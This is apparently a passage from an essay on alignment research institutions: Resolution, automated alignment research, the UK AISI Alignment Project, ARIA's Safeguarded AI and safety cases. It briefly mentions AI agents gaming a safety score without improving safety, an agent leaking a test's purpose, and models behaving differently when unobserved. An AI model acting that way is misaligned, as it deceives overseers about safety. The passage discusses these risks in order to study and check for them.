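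Small groups have more reason to worry, because the field is short of people experienced enough to lead a team, and Resolution's founders acknowledge that they will compete for those people. Resolution pays far more than universities and other nonprofits usually do, though less than AI companies do when equity is included. At launch, it also had no plans to hire people who still needed much mentoring, so it could draw senior researchers away from the places that train junior ones.

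To compensate, the founders set aside a small part of the grant to fund research elsewhere, and they intend to publish quickly and hope to share their tools. These measures depend on their goodwill, and a grant does little to make up for the loss of a group's leader. The merger has already reduced the number of independent organizations by one. But Timaeus's researchers evidently thought they would achieve more by merging, and nobody has shown that separate small groups were about to succeed.

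Resolution's agent foundations team is an early test of the federated design. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduced five researchers who will continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which stopped supporting such work in 2024. They include Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction. McAleese counted only eight people working on agent foundations in 2025, so Resolution may now employ a large share of the field.

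Gillen thinks the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superhuman AI arrives soon, and he generally considers efforts to slow or stop the AI race a higher priority than technical work. He worried that Resolution's interest in automated research might speed up AI progress, and he wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed everything else it does. He also wants curiosity to guide the team, because researchers who think only about risk can drift away from the most deeply confusing questions.

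Resolution accepted a team on these terms, which suggests that its promise of autonomy is real, at least at the beginning. It is less clear whether the team will take part in the exchange of ideas that justified having a single organization. The team plans to take interns and junior researchers eventually, which would answer part of the complaint about mentoring.

### Theory as a check on automated research

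Resolution is betting mainly that AI can do much of the research. By late 2025 AI agents had become good enough at programming to run many experiments. Shortly before the launch, a frontier model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. AI has since proved far more famous theorems, so a lack of mathematical ability is no longer a good reason to doubt the plan.

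It is hard to decide which of an AI agent's results to believe. An agent told to improve a safety score may find a way to raise the score without making anything safer. A proof is harder to fake, because a computer can check each step. Theory also produces predictions that experiments can test, so a false idea has to pass two different kinds of check. Resolution's founders give this as a reason to keep theory and experiment together, and it is a stronger reason now than when people did all the work, because AI agents can produce mistakes much faster than people can.

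A checked proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether a theorem defines "safe" correctly and whether its assumptions match a real training run closely enough. The founders accept this, and note that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Shortly before the launch, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing alignment research might lead people to release a dangerous model by mistake, even if the systems were not secretly working against anyone. Irving and another founder, Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the paper and then decided to try the approach anyway.

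Bowkis and colleagues separate "crisp" tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about how a model will behave when it has real power. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch, because training rewards work that human judges approve of and so leaves the errors they miss. Some of the AI's errors will also be ones a human researcher would probably not make. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

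Even if each result is sound, treating the results as independent can also overstate the combined evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new model is dangerous, and ten papers each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten in effect repeat a single piece of evidence, they count as one paper and the chance is still one in three. If they share a mistaken assumption and would have reported the same results whether or not the model was safe, they provide no evidence and the chance stays at one in two.

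In physics, later experiments usually expose such a mistake, but in alignment it may not be exposed until the dangerous model is released. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how to train agents that are reliable on fuzzy tasks from the beginning. Scalable oversight might help, but existing methods such as debate don't include a way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

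One of the usual arguments for separate institutions is that a university, a nonprofit and a company ordinarily check each other, because their researchers have different training and habits. That argument is weaker if all three give the work to the same AI model, since they may make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. Resolution plans to have models from different developers check one another's work, which should help. A funder that wants a second opinion should ask which models produced it, as well as which institution.

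Scientists in other fields already report a similar shift in what slows their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of it on more research. Many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and many wanted help checking what AI produced. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists, and the hours are the scientists' own estimates. The growing backlogs are more persuasive, since Google has little to gain from reporting them.

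AI helps less with laboratory experiments, as Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Alignment researchers have an advantage because their experiments run on computers, but the most informative tests need frontier models and a lot of computing power. If ideas become easy to generate while tests stay expensive, AI companies will gain an advantage over universities, and outside researchers' access to models will matter more.

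### The Alignment Project

Members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, some of whom later left for Resolution, ran the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers in many disciplines. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 it announced 60 awards and said the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

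Some of the money went to problems that companies have little reason to study. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and how making a system forget on purpose might change its behavior. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

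The fund addresses the main weakness of university research by offering computing power as well as money. Grantees can also consult the institute's own alignment researchers, but the fund does not promise them access to unreleased models. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also members of the coalition behind the fund, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Their support shows that companies will pay for research they do not control, though it doesn't oblige them to use the results.

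It is too soon to judge the research because the grants are less than a year old. But only about one applicant in 13 won a grant, so a lack of money was holding back at least some plausible work outside the companies.

The fund has been less successful at providing continuity. In February the institute promised a second round for the summer. By August it said on its website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The departure of its chief scientist and several colleagues may have contributed. If so, a handful of resignations disrupted a program with a dozen or more funders. A single grant with no clear successor is a weak incentive for an academic deciding whether to move into alignment. Myers found that scientists need a great deal of money to change topic, and they would presumably want it to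 last.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The British government has also tried the ARPA model, in which a director with wide discretion pays outside teams to pursue one goal. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work, with mathematical guarantees of safety, in areas such as electricity supply. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each guarantee first.

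The approach relies on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an engineer can show that a power grid will settle after a disturbance by finding a quantity that always decreases until the grid comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It may be impossible for a person to find such a quantity for a grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI can search for one, and a small trusted program can check the result without trusting the AI.

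ARIA has changed the program substantially. It had planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI that could use these mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls saying shortly before applications closed that he would probably reject them all, because ordinary frontier models would soon be able to do the job. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work, nearly a third of the program's budget, into the mathematical tools.

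ARIA later cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make the riskiest AI openly available, but this had proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave another reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program, which ends in 2027, now focuses on letting large numbers of AI agents write software with proofs that it works correctly.

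This shows the benefit of the ARPA model's speed. A grant committee might have spent £18 million on AI that was out of date before the team finished. But the decision was hard on the applicants, who had nearly completed their proposals. A researcher with a secure job can absorb such a loss more easily than a startup.

Rapid progress in AI hurt the applied parts of the program but helped the theoretical part, because the mathematics became more valuable as the models that could use it improved. This supports the idea that slow-changing subjects are safer to place outside AI companies. But the program's purpose has also shifted toward verified software, which would make society harder to attack, including by AI, but would not make an AI system pursue what its users intend. A funder who supported the original plan as alignment research would therefore now be paying largely for other work.

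### Safety cases as a shared target

Universities, nonprofits, public funders and companies could work separately and still contribute to one result if they agreed on what it should look like. Some researchers who want more basic science in the field have proposed the safety case as that result. It would create a trading zone like the one Galison described at the Radiation Laboratory, where physicists and engineers cooperated without sharing a theory.

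In nuclear power, for example, American regulators expect a reactor's designer to show that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens if each safety system fails, and combine the probabilities. They can do this because physicists have already explained how reactors behave.

A safety case for an AI model would have similar steps but much weaker science behind them. One step might be the claim that the model behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Red-teamers could test the claim, interpretability researchers could look for signs that the model detects when it is being observed, and learning theorists could work out when training should make a model behave differently if unobserved. The theorists would only need to know which gap in the argument their theorem might fill, and would not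 have to study products.

The proposal's supporters concede that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a very capable AI. They also expect communication problems. Engineers can usually see why interpretability matters to them, but few can follow the language agent foundations researchers use, so someone would have to translate.

Developers now write safety cases, and OpenAI is letting Transluce read some of its own. This audits finished arguments, whereas the proposal is to use safety cases to decide what theorists should study next. The closest example of that may be the work of Bowkis and colleagues. They began with the safety assessment that an automated research program would have to produce, asked how it could go wrong, and arrived at a basic question about debate, namely how to combine pieces of evidence that share hidden errors. But a single team did all of this, and there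 is no well-known example of a company and an outside institute dividing one safety case between them.

A company could try this fairly cheaply by publishing the safety case for a model already on sale and marking the claims it finds hardest to defend. A public fund could then invite proposals on those claims, and the company could use any good answers in its next safety case. The main risk, which Bowkis and colleagues describe, is that each group assumes the others have checked the parts it does not understand. The company would therefore need to pay somebody to examine the whole argument.
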